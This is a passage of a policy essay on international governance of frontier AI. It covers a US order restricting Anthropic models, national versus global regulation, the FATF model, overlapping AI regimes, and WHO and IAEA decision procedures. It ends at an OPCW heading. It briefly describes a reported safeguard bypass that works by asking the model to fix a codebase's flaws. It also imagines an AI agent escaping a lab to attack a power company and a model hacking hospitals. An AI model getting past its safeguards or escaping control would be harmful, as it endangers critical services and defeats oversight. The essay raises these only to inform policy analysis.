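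The letter did not detail the government's security concern. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a possible way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. After reviewing a demonstration, the company said the model had found a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any bypass.

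Much of Anthropic's defence depended on how broadly the technique worked. A narrow bypass gets a model to help with certain forbidden requests, while a universal one works on a wide range of them. Testers, including the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards before its release without finding a universal bypass. Anthropic admitted that somebody would probably find one eventually.

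These claims come from Anthropic, which had the most to lose, and the government may have had secret evidence of something worse. However, the letter contained no specifics that an outsider could weigh against Anthropic's account.

The lack of public evidence also left the government's motives open to suspicion. UC Today's *Why the US Restricted Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable* pointed out that officials had been able to use the model during months of closed testing but acted only after the public launch. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over limits the company wanted in its contracts. Neither fact proves bad faith, and some bypasses are found only when far more people start using a model.

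Anthropic complied but said that applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases. It wanted governments to be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

The models were off for about 18 days, until the end of June. It is unclear whether the Commerce Department dropped its concern or Anthropic did something to satisfy it. The department had judged the evidence and authorised the restriction by itself, without placing either model in a published risk category. This let it issue the order very quickly, but left Anthropic with no stated test for having the order lifted.

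### The American case against a world regulator

At the UN, the Trump administration has rejected global AI governance in favour of national expertise and rules. At home it prefers voluntary commitments from companies. Støre said he heard the American president treat victory over China as all that mattered, according to reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*, a Greek version of a Wall Street Journal report.

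A reasonable argument for the American position is that voters can remove a government that restricts AI badly, but not a world regulator. A national agency can also quickly change a rule that turns out to be wrong. This argument is weaker for people outside the United States, who cannot vote in its elections.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on AI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord morally binding. It has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

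The accord could still have some legal effect, because American consumer law forbids companies to deceive customers. A company that advertised an outside audit and never had one might face legal action, but one that openly left the accord would probably face only criticism. The government also kept the powers it used against Anthropic in June, so the companies have reason to keep officials satisfied even where the accord is vague.

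The American government also blocked American companies from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models for safety tests, then lifted the block on 11 October, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*. If a state can block this access, its allies need its permission to test unreleased models developed there.

The United States joins small groups when their purpose suits it. On 16 November it signed the San Francisco Declaration with nine other countries, including the United Arab Emirates. They promised to protect sensitive AI technology, infrastructure and supply chains, according to The National's *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026). Such an agreement helps protect a model from theft, but does not address whether the model's owner should be allowed to sell it.

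### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China could together restrict most of the leading developers without anyone else's vote. They are far from agreeing to do so, but they have begun to talk. Their senior officials met on 20 September 2026 and promised further discussions on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. After Trump's summit with Xi Jinping that week, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, which Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Washington calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue"; the name in a Chinese statement was "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

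The two governments planned their next exchange by November. It is unclear whether it took place.

A warning channel can be useful even between rivals. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other at once about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon, so that neither would mistake it for an attack. An AI agent that escaped from an American laboratory and broke into a Chinese power company could cause a similar misunderstanding. An early call would let the American government explain what had happened and share technical details that might help the company stop the agent.

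Such a channel works only if both sides use it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In an AI incident, the government also has to learn about the escape from the company first. Even a prompt warning would not oblige either country to restrict the model. Other countries with victims would depend on the two governments to inform them.

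### The September statement and the Paris Call

The statement that Norway and Finland launched on 21 September 2026 began with text messages. Støre told the Wall Street Journal that Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, agreed within ten minutes to join, according to reporter.gr.

The signatories declared that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control. They wanted companies to adopt safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation" and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments and regional organisations to develop common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and help countries in every region get expertise and trustworthy tests. The possible new institution would build on existing international arrangements.

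The signatories demanded mandatory testing from companies, but a company cannot make a test mandatory for its competitors. Governments can do so by law, though the signatories did not promise to pass one. They also did not say what states could decide once the proposed institution had called them together.

Reports differ on how many countries signed. The list published by Finland's president has 22 signatories, including Finland's president and prime minister and the president of the European Commission, so it covers 20 countries. The Straits Times also reports 20. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports 21 countries plus the Commission, probably because it counts Finland twice.

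Other accounts give a figure of more than 30 countries. The statement stayed open to further leaders, so the larger number probably reflects later endorsements rather than a second statement. It is too large to come from confusion with the Paris Call, which France launched on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. All except France had signed the statement in September, so the two original lists together contain only 21 countries. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also names Japan as a supporter of the Paris Call, which would bring the total to 22.

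The Paris Call mentions the September statement as earlier work. Unlike that statement, it has company signatories as well as governments. Ten companies signed, including Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive test findings in a standard format. They also promised to follow safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the companies accepted some independent testing and promised to give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong.

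American companies can make promises to foreign governments even when their own government does not take part. France or Canada can then hold OpenAI to its promises, at least in public. But the United States could still stop the company from keeping a promise to share an unreleased model, as it did with Britain's testers.

The official copies also differ slightly, in that the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the urgent priorities and the Canadian copy does not. Canada may have published an earlier draft, but verification is also the part of an agreement that governments and companies find hardest to accept.

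*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA criticised the Paris Call for having no means of enforcement. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the text, but that it would fail without regulators to follow it up. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, so a company that kept its promises might lose customers to one that had made none.

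Most countries behind the September statement use frontier models but do not host the leading developers. Carney has proposed a global body for technological stability that would help set rules and limits. He formerly chaired the Financial Stability Board, through which finance ministries, central banks and regulators coordinate their policies without a treaty.

### How the Financial Action Task Force reaches non-members

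The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. It has about 40 members and no founding treaty. Its recommendations are not legally binding, but more than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow them.

The FATF and its regional partner bodies send assessors to check a country's laws and how well they work. A country with serious failings usually gets a year to improve. If it makes too little progress, the FATF's members can agree to put it on the "grey list", with a plan of reforms and deadlines. Assessors visit the country before it is taken off the list. Countries with the worst failings go on a blacklist, and the FATF can ask governments to take countermeasures, such as limiting financial dealings with them.

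Much of the pressure comes from private firms. A bank in London or New York that sees a country on a list may ask its customers there for more documents, delay payments or close accounts. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper by Kida and Paetzold, estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of a country's economic output. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), by Julia Morse, found that listed countries were quicker to make terrorist financing a crime.

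The Philippines was one of 15 countries and territories on the FATF's first blacklist in June 2000. None of the 15 was an FATF member. The Philippines enacted its first law against money laundering on 29 September 2001, one day before the FATF's deadline. The FATF found the law too weak and threatened countermeasures. In March 2003 the Philippines amended the law and lowered the threshold for reporting bank transactions from 4 million pesos to 500,000. The FATF took the country off the list in February 2005.

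A similar group for AI could list countries that let developers release dangerous models without tests or leave the weights poorly protected. Chip sellers and cloud companies would then question customers there more closely, and some would stop serving them. This might work well against a small country that tried to attract developers with lenient laws, because it would gain little if nobody would sell those developers chips.

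It would work much less well against the United States or China. The FATF's lists are effective because its members include the countries with the largest banks, above all the United States, whose currency is used for most international trade. The September signatories have no comparable leverage over American developers. The Netherlands could stop ASML from selling machines to American factories, but this would harm Dutch industry and close allies long before it affected a finished model.

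The FATF also judges countries rather than individual products. An AI group that copied it would still need someone to test the hospital-hacking model and someone to order it off the market. The Philippines spent more than four and a half years on the FATF's list. Such pressure could push a country to pass a good law in advance, but it would be too slow to help in an emergency.

### Rules for countries without a seat

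Critics say the FATF imposes rules on countries that had no part in writing them. The first blacklist made this easy to believe, because it listed no FATF members, even though criminals also used banks in member countries. A listed government could legally ignore the FATF, but its people and businesses would suffer the consequences.

The organisation has answered part of this criticism. It has put its own members on the grey list, including Türkiye in 2021 and South Africa in 2023, and its regional bodies let non-members take part in assessments. In 2024 it said it would give less priority to the least developed countries unless they posed a significant risk. Its standards also have wider backing, because in 2005 the UN Security Council strongly urged all states to apply them. Countries outside the membership still have no vote on their own listing.

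Outside pressure can also lead to bad laws. After an unfavourable FATF assessment, Türkiye passed a law in December 2020 that gave the government broad powers over charities, and human rights groups said it went far beyond what the FATF had asked for. Pressure to control dangerous models could have the same effect.

Supporters of small groups can reply that other countries would not gain a say if such groups did not exist. When the Commerce Department sent its letter in June, Anthropic's foreign customers lost both models, and their governments had no vote on the order. Several governments acting together would at least have to persuade one another, and each might notice a mistake or a hidden motive that the others had missed. They could also act sooner than the whole UN membership.

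That reply is convincing for a short restriction on a model that several governments have tested. It is weaker for permanent rules, where a delay of some months does less harm and gives the group time to consult outsiders. The members also have commercial interests. Countries that make chips and host data centres could set standards that their own companies already meet, then list a new competitor for failing them. A group could reduce this risk by publishing its criteria before assessing anyone and applying them to its own members first.

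## Overlapping regimes and the gaps between them

A group of states that wrote its own criteria for dangerous models would join a long list of international bodies that deal with AI. Geith and colleagues examined more than a hundred such institutions in 2025 and found no hierarchy and only a weak division of labour among them, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026). Scholars call this arrangement a regime complex, where a regime is a set of rules on one subject together with any body that runs it.

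### What the main regimes can do

The table shows the position in late 2026.

| Regime | Members | Legal force | Power to classify a frontier model | Power to restrict one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI principles | 47 adherents in 2024, including the EU | Recommendation | None | None |
| G7 Hiroshima process | G7 and EU, with a wider group of supporters | Voluntary code for companies | None; companies assess themselves | None |
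| Council of Europe convention on AI | Open to the Council's 46 states and some others, including the US and Japan | Binding on states that ratify, once in force | None; each state assesses risks | None; each state must consider banning some uses |
| AI summits | Varies; 28 countries and the EU signed at Bletchley | Political declarations | None | None |
| Network of testing institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its launch in 2024 | Voluntary cooperation | None; members run joint tests | None |
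| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | All 193 members in 2021 | Recommendation | None | None |
| ITU and ISO standards | 194 states in the ITU; standards bodies from more than 170 countries in ISO | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires them | None, but they can define terms and tests | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | 38 signatories | Treaty | None among its reported functions | None among its reported functions |
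| Chemical weapons body (OPCW) | 193 states | Binding treaty | None; it classifies chemicals | None; it inspects chemical sites |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Nearly 190 states | Binding treaty | None; it has no inspectors | None |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | More than 125 states | Binding rules on some weapons, none specific to AI | None | None |

None of these bodies has the European Commission's power under the EU AI Act to place a frontier model in an official risk category or order it off the market. The treaties already in force concern weapons, and the one written specifically to regulate AI leaves most decisions to its members.

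That treaty is the Council of Europe's convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. JURIST's *Council of Europe opens world's first global AI treaty for signature* (2024) called it the first legally binding global treaty on AI. It enters into force after five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe members. The United States signed it in 2024 but would have to ratify it to be bound. In June 2025 the European Commission proposed that the EU conclude it (*ANNEXES to the Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2025).

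The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (2024) requires parties to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its principles apply directly to public authorities. For private companies, each state may apply them or take "other appropriate measures", and it can change its choice at any time. The treaty excludes defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights. A model capable of hacking hospitals would therefore mostly fall outside the treaty before its release, unless its developer tested it on a real hospital's network.

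China proposed WAICO in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, including Russia, Brazil, Serbia, ten African states and twelve Asian ones (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its main functions include harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a summary by the RCC, a communications body of mostly former Soviet states.

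Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, including Iran, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)). By November the total was 38, according to Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026). Klerk.ru says that both the agreement and Russia's decree accepting it took effect on 26 November, so it is unclear whether the treaty is in force for all signatories.

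### How many states take part

In 2024 the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, an expert group appointed by Secretary-General António Guterres, counted the participants in seven AI initiatives outside the UN. These were the OECD principles, the G20 principles, the drafting group for the Council of Europe convention, a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a statement by G7 ministers, and the declarations of the Bletchley and Seoul summits. The body's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) reports that seven states belonged to all seven and 118 belonged to none. The 118 included 48 of Africa's 54 states, but none of the 29 in the UN's Western European and Others Group.

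The seven states were the members of the G7. Since one of the initiatives was a G7 statement, no other country could have belonged to all of them. The figure of 118 is more informative, but the count left out UNESCO's recommendation and the two General Assembly resolutions of 2024, which had worldwide support. It therefore does not mean that those states had no part in any AI agreement.

The number of states outside every such initiative is almost certainly lower now, because Cuba, Togo and Tanzania, which took part in none of the seven, have since signed the WAICO agreement. Every UN member can also attend the Global Dialogue. The Western initiatives have changed too. The Global Partnership merged with the OECD's AI work in 2024, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris summit's statement in February 2025. The United States is due to leave UNESCO at the end of December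 2026.

The United States has built its own group, Pax Silica, which produced the San Francisco Declaration in November. The signatories included India, Israel, Japan, Qatar and Singapore, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were due to sign soon afterwards.

Guey and colleagues see a second pole forming around China. They coded 15 AI instruments and institutions by who may join, how much formal structure they have and what they emphasise. Western-led bodies mostly chose members by shared values and emphasised rights and safety. Only WAICO and an earlier Chinese initiative combined membership open to every state with an emphasis on sovereignty and development. They coded WAICO from its proposed design because the study came out before the signing.

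Memberships so far overlap more than a division into two poles would suggest. Brazil adheres to the OECD principles and co-founded WAICO, while Georgia has signed both the WAICO agreement and the Council of Europe convention. China invited the EU to join WAICO after the EU joined Pax Silica, according to Zerkalo.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ* (2026), which relied on a report by the Brussels outlet Rapporteur. Governments seem to join any body that offers them something. Tanzania may gain training and technology from WAICO, but it has no more say than before over the release of a model developed in California.

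### How overlap does harm

Two regimes can put the same model in different categories. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk but below California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for a "frontier model". A Kenyan regulator who wanted to borrow a foreign category because she had no laboratory of her own would have to decide which threshold was right.

A government can also take a question to the forum most likely to give the answer it wants. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, give the example of intellectual property. Developing countries wanted the UN's trade and development body to deal with it, but richer states pushed it into the World Intellectual Property Organization and then the World Trade Organization (WTO), where they got stronger protection for their companies. They note that the most successful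 cases of such "forum shopping" have mostly been led by the United States.

Forum shopping can also revive a stalled proposal. Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI in 2018. After the United States blocked it at the G7 in 2019, negotiations moved to the OECD and led to the Global Partnership on AI. Campaigners against landmines likewise left a slow UN forum and obtained a ban in a separate treaty, although the United States, Russia and China have never joined it.

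The danger of forum shopping over frontier systems is greatest while governments are still negotiating rules. A host state that disliked binding tests could insist on discussing them at a summit, because summits produce only declarations. Once a law exists, a company cannot escape it by preferring another forum. A developer that sells in Europe has to obey the AI Act even if it also attends OECD meetings.

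Overlap also means more reports. If a model seriously disrupted a French hospital, the EU's code of practice would call for a first report within two days. California's law generally allows 15 days for the incidents it covers, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Companies in the Hiroshima process also send the OECD voluntary reports on how they manage risks. A large developer can afford this, but in the first hours of an attack, filling in different forms takes engineers away from responding to it. Duplication does make it harder for a regulator to bury an embarrassing report if another regulator has a copy.

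Overlapping regimes are harder on poor countries and campaign groups, which cannot send someone to every meeting. Zambia's November complaint about funding concerned only one of these meetings, the Global Dialogue.

### A risk that no body owns

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) probably has the most relevant expertise of any international body on whether an AI model could help someone make a nerve agent. Its treaty has 193 parties, including the United States and China, and its members can decide by vote when they cannot reach consensus. It inspects chemical sites that states declare, and the treaty lists dangerous chemicals in three schedules according to their risks and uses.

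An AI model could plausibly design a nerve agent that is not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules. In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, reported that a drug-discovery model had generated about 40,000 potentially toxic molecules in less than six hours, including the nerve agent VX, after they set it to favour toxicity. They made none of the molecules, and turning a design into a weapon would still take much more work.

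The Chemical Weapons Convention already forbids anyone to make the new agent, because it bans all toxic chemicals intended as weapons, whether or not it lists them. But OPCW inspectors have nothing to inspect until someone starts acquiring chemicals. The AI developer may have test results showing that its model gives useful help with making such an agent, but the OPCW has no right to see them.

Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, describes this gap. The OPCW reported in March 2026 that AI tools let researchers find ways to make chemicals faster and with less expertise. It consults companies and encourages governments to develop shared norms, but it cannot require an AI company to submit its tests or consult OPCW staff before a release. Anthropic advertised for a manager with at least five years' experience in chemical weapons or explosives defence, and OpenAI reportedly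 had a similar vacancy. The people they hire may be very good, but their managers can overrule them and need not share their findings with the OPCW.

Sofi wants the law to make companies submit the results of weapons-related tests to an outside body qualified to judge them. For chemistry, the obvious choice is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which already has rules for protecting chemical plants' secrets. The test records would be dangerous if they leaked, so they should go to a few cleared specialists rather than to 193 governments. Amending the Chemical Weapons Convention might take years, but the United States could require its own companies by law to share their results, which would cover many of the leading models.

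Other risks have even less international oversight. The Biological Weapons Convention has a small support office and no inspectorate. No comparable weapons treaty covers cyberattacks. A UN convention that states began signing in October 2025 obliges its parties to punish computer crime, but it creates no body to test AI models. The hospital-hacking model would therefore concern the police of many countries, but no international organisation would be responsible for examining it.

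### One central body or many

Cihon and colleagues asked whether one organisation should take over AI governance work that is scattered across many bodies. They treated centralisation as a matter of degree, with world trade highly centralised and environmental policy more fragmented.

Their first argument for centralisation is that a central body can carry more political weight. The WTO became so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures that might conflict with its rules. No environmental body had equivalent authority, and environmental treaties sometimes worked against one another. The 1987 Montreal Protocol protected the ozone layer but encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments took nearly three decades to agree to phase them down. A central AI body could notice such a conflict sooner. It would also save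 governments from funding several secretariats that compete for the same machine learning experts.

The case against a large AI institution is that such bodies are slow to build and hard to change. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries negotiated a 26% cut in tariffs in eight months, while the round that began in 1986 took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut among 125 parties. If an AI organisation took that long to negotiate, its first rules could cover models that were no longer in use.

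A central body can also fail badly when circumstances change, and a public failure could discredit later, better proposals. If companies capture the body, they gain influence over everything it regulates. But capture is also possible in a fragmented system, because powerful countries and companies can afford to send representatives to every forum and smaller ones cannot.

Another difficulty is that strict rules drive states away, so the rules that everyone accepts tend to be weak. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement limited its legal obligations so that the American president could join without Senate approval, but the United States still left. Cihon and colleagues thought that separate AI agreements on narrow subjects might attract powerful states that would refuse a single broad one.

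They concluded that a well-designed central body could help, but a bad one might be worse than fragmentation. They recommended watching whether existing bodies contradicted one another, coordinated their work and filled gaps without being told to.

Several later authors have defended a set of linked institutions. *Global AI governance: barriers and pathways forward* (Roberts, Hine, Taddeo and Floridi, 2024) argued that rivalry between states and the poor condition of international institutions made an ambitious new organisation unrealistic. It recommended strengthening existing bodies and the coordination between them, which would also leave more room to adapt. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Klein and Patrick, 2024) also expected several institutions with different functions rather than one. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence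 recommended only a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to connect its proposals. It reported that monitoring and enforcement would first need treaty obligations, and that the case for giving an institution those functions had not yet been made.

Events since 2020 give both sides some support. The Global Partnership merged with the OECD's work without a central authority, which is the kind of consolidation that defenders of linked institutions hoped for. But nobody has filled the gap over cyberattacks, and neither of the two newly added organisations, WAICO and Pax Silica, claims to do so.

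Defenders of overlapping regimes are most persuasive about research, standards and training, where several bodies can try different approaches at little risk. Their case is weaker when a restriction is urgent, because bodies that cannot order a model off the market will not gain that power by coordinating better. A new central body would also lack that power unless the host states agreed to grant it. Cihon and colleagues allowed for this when they warned that the underlying problem might be geopolitical rather than structural.

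### Partial remedies

Some improvements need much less consent than a new organisation, and shared definitions need the least. The Council of Europe's treaty and the EU AI Act both define an "AI system" in terms very close to the OECD's, although nothing required this. Technical standards are less orderly. The number of AI standards in the three main families grew from 3 in 2018 to 117 by mid-2024, and the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence found no agreed definitions for routine terms such as "safety" and "fairness". It proposed an exchange that would keep a register of definitions and of standards for evaluating AI.

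Even if governments could not agree on a single definition of a dangerous cyber capability, a register would let a tester state which one she had used.

Under mutual recognition, a regulator accepts tests done in another country instead of repeating them. OECD countries have done this for chemicals since 1981. If a laboratory follows agreed methods and passes inspections, the other participating governments must accept its safety data, but each decides whether to allow the chemical. Sharing test data while leaving decisions to each country would also suit AI. For example, Kenya could accept a British finding that a model breaks into hospital networks in 40% of attempts, then set a stricter limit than Britain does.

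AI testing is not yet ready for mutual recognition of results. A chemical is the same substance in every laboratory, but a model's results depend on its safeguards, the tools it can use and how thoroughly testers probe it. The testing institutes' joint exercises are a sensible start because they can show how much results vary before any government has to rely on them. Recognition would also have to apply to an exact version of the model, since the developer can change it quickly.

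Regulators could share a register of AI incidents while keeping separate databases. Since 1999 the CVE programme has given publicly known software flaws individual numbers, so that people using different databases can tell when they are discussing the same flaw. AI incidents could be numbered in the same way, and regulators in Brussels and Sacramento could attach their own reports to each number. In 2025 the OECD published a common reporting format with 29 items, seven of which are mandatory for anyone using it. A numbering system would also need reliable funding. The CVE programme depends on the US government, and its funding nearly lapsed in April 2025.

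The hardest remedy to agree on is a rule about which body acts first. EU data protection law has such a rule. The regulator in the country where a company has its European headquarters leads cross-border cases. For many American technology companies, that is the Irish regulator, which other regulators have often complained was too slow. In an emergency, those regulators can impose measures in their own countries for up to three months.

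An AI version could give the host state the first chance to act on a dangerous model, then encourage other countries to restrict it on their own territory if the host had done nothing within, say, ten days. The United States would have the first chance to act on most of the leading models, which might make the rule easier for it to accept and harder for China. Ten days may be too long if the model is already attacking hospitals, so governments would need to be free to protect their own networks immediately and would have to tell the others what they had done.

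## How health, nuclear, chemical and aviation bodies divide these powers

Governments have had to decide who acts first against epidemics, nuclear material, chemical weapons and unsafe aircraft, which are also dangers that cross borders. They set up an organisation with nearly worldwide membership for each. None of the four can order a company to stop selling a product. They differ in who makes the official finding (one person, a council or all the members) and in what follows from it.

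### The World Health Organization

The World Health Organization (WHO) depends on governments for most of its information. Its International Health Regulations had 196 parties in September 2025, according to the WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025). A government that detects a possible international emergency must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing it. The WHO may also follow up reports from other sources, and the government has 24 hours to send a first reply. If the government declines the WHO's help and the risk is large enough, the WHO should share what it knows with other states. But WHO staff cannot enter a country without permission.

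The WHO's Director-General decides whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern", meaning an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. The World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024) sets out the current procedure. The Director-General first consults the state where the outbreak is happening. If they have not agreed within 48 hours, the question goes to an emergency committee of experts. The state may put its case to the committee but cannot have the meeting postponed. The committee advises the Director-General, who makes the final decision.

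The Director-General then issues temporary recommendations, which the regulations define as "non-binding advice". They expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them. Governments may take stricter measures than the WHO advises. If they turn away foreign travellers or goods, or hold them for more than 24 hours, they must explain the health reasons within 48 hours and review the measures within three months. The WHO can ask a government to reconsider, but it cannot penalise one that refuses.

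The emergency committee first discussed the new coronavirus on 22 and 23 January 2020. By the second day China had confirmed 557 cases, 17 of them fatal, and the virus was spreading from person to person. The members disagreed, and the committee advised against declaring an emergency. WHO (2020) reported that several members thought it was too early, given the "restrictive and binary nature" of the choice. A week later China had 7,711 confirmed cases, and there were 83 more in 18 other countries. The committee changed its advice on 30 January, and the Director-General declared an emergency (WHO, *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005)*, 2020).

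It is hard to know how much that week mattered. An independent panel led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, concluded in 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January. But the panel found that many governments did little in the month after the declaration. Others went further than the WHO wanted. The committee had not recommended any travel or trade restrictions, but the day after the declaration the United States announced that it would bar most foreigners who had recently been in China. An earlier declaration might have persuaded some governments to prepare, but the WHO could not have forced them to.

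In 2022 the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency over mpox, then called monkeypox, without the committee's support. On 23 June its members were 11 to 3 against a declaration. When they met again on 21 July, 9 were against and 6 in favour. WHO (2022) reports that 15 of the 16 members took part in the July meeting and reached no consensus. Tedros declared the emergency on 23 July, after reported cases had risen from 3,040 to more than 16,000 in a month.

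The 2022 mpox declaration was the first under the current regulations that a committee had not recommended. WHO Director-General Tedros said at a press conference that the committee does not formally vote and that he had acted as a "tie-breaker" (WHO, 2022). Its members had split nine to six against a declaration, so there was no tie, but he could still make one because the regulations require him only to consider the committee's advice.

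Governments are probably willing to give one official this much discretion because a declaration obliges them to do little. An AI body with the same design could declare an emergency within days if a model were spreading through hospital networks. If the declaration automatically took the model off the market, governments would want stronger evidence and probably a vote, which would delay the decision.

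In January 2020 the committee twice asked the WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert, below a full emergency. The amended regulations, in force since 19 September 2025, instead added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency". This is an international emergency caused by a communicable disease that has spread widely, overwhelmed health systems and caused serious social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so. The emergency must also require rapid international action. The Director-General also decides whether an event qualifies. The recommendations are still not binding, and the new committee that helps states carry out the regulations must work in a "non-punitive" manner.

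The amendments took effect without each government having to ratify them. South Centre (2025), a research organisation of developing countries, explains that governments became bound unless they rejected the amendments or entered reservations by 19 July 2025. The United States rejected them, and its withdrawal from the WHO took effect in January 2026. A few other countries also opted out, mainly on grounds of national sovereignty, which South Centre called misguided.

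An opt-out rule would suit AI thresholds that need frequent updates, because a slow or undecided government would not delay the others. But the rule cannot bind a government determined to stay out, which may be the government that matters most for frontier systems.

### The International Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has its own inspectors. States without nuclear weapons that join the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty must sign an agreement that lets these inspectors in. The inspectors check records of nuclear material, install cameras and seals, and take samples. The agency's Director General reports the results to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states.

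The IAEA's Board decides by a simple majority of the votes cast whether a state has broken its agreement, and no member has a veto. The agency's statute requires the Board to report non-compliance to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. The agency can withdraw its technical help, but only the Security Council or individual governments can impose trade or financial sanctions.

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed two secret nuclear sites. By November 2003 the Director General had reported that Iran had hidden work on uranium enrichment and plutonium for many years. The Board condemned the concealment but avoided the term "non-compliance". Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran at the time, and a formal finding of non-compliance would have sent the case to the Security Council.

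The talks later broke down, and the Board made the finding on 24 September 2005. The vote was 22 to 1, with Venezuela against and 12 members abstaining, including Russia and China. The Board put off its report to the Security Council until 4 February 2006, when it voted 27 to 3 to send one, this time with Russian and Chinese support. On 31 July the Council voted 14 to 1 to give Iran a month to suspend enrichment. Iran refused, and on 23 December the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1737, which imposed the first UN sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme. States had to stop supplying sensitive nuclear and missile technology and freeze the assets of 10 organisations and 12 people.

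The sanctions came fifteen months after the Board's finding and more than three years after the inspectors had established the main facts. In the meantime, Iran announced in April 2006 that it had enriched uranium to the level used in power stations. The delay helped persuade Russia and China, and the Council could not have acted without them. But if governments took that long to agree on a dangerous AI model, its developer could have replaced it several times.

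The Board made a second finding against Iran on 12 June 2025, over Iran's failure since 2019 to explain nuclear material at undeclared places. Nineteen members voted in favour, three (Russia, China and Burkina Faso) voted against, 11 abstained and two did not vote. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day. Israel had been preparing the attack for months, so the vote was hardly the cause, but Iran accused the agency of helping to justify the attack. An Iranian law suspending cooperation with the agency took effect on 2 July. UN sanctions on Iran returned that September through a separate procedure.

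The IAEA's system keeps inspectors from imposing penalties and lets governments decide what to call the inspectors' findings. In November 2003 the Board chose a milder term for Iran's conduct, but this did not make the conduct lawful. A council that classified AI models would face similar pressure to soften its wording if its members were in trade talks with the developer's home state. It could publish the test results before voting, so that others could see whether it ignored them. It would also need a plan in case a host state responded to an adverse finding by shutting the testers out.

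### The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons

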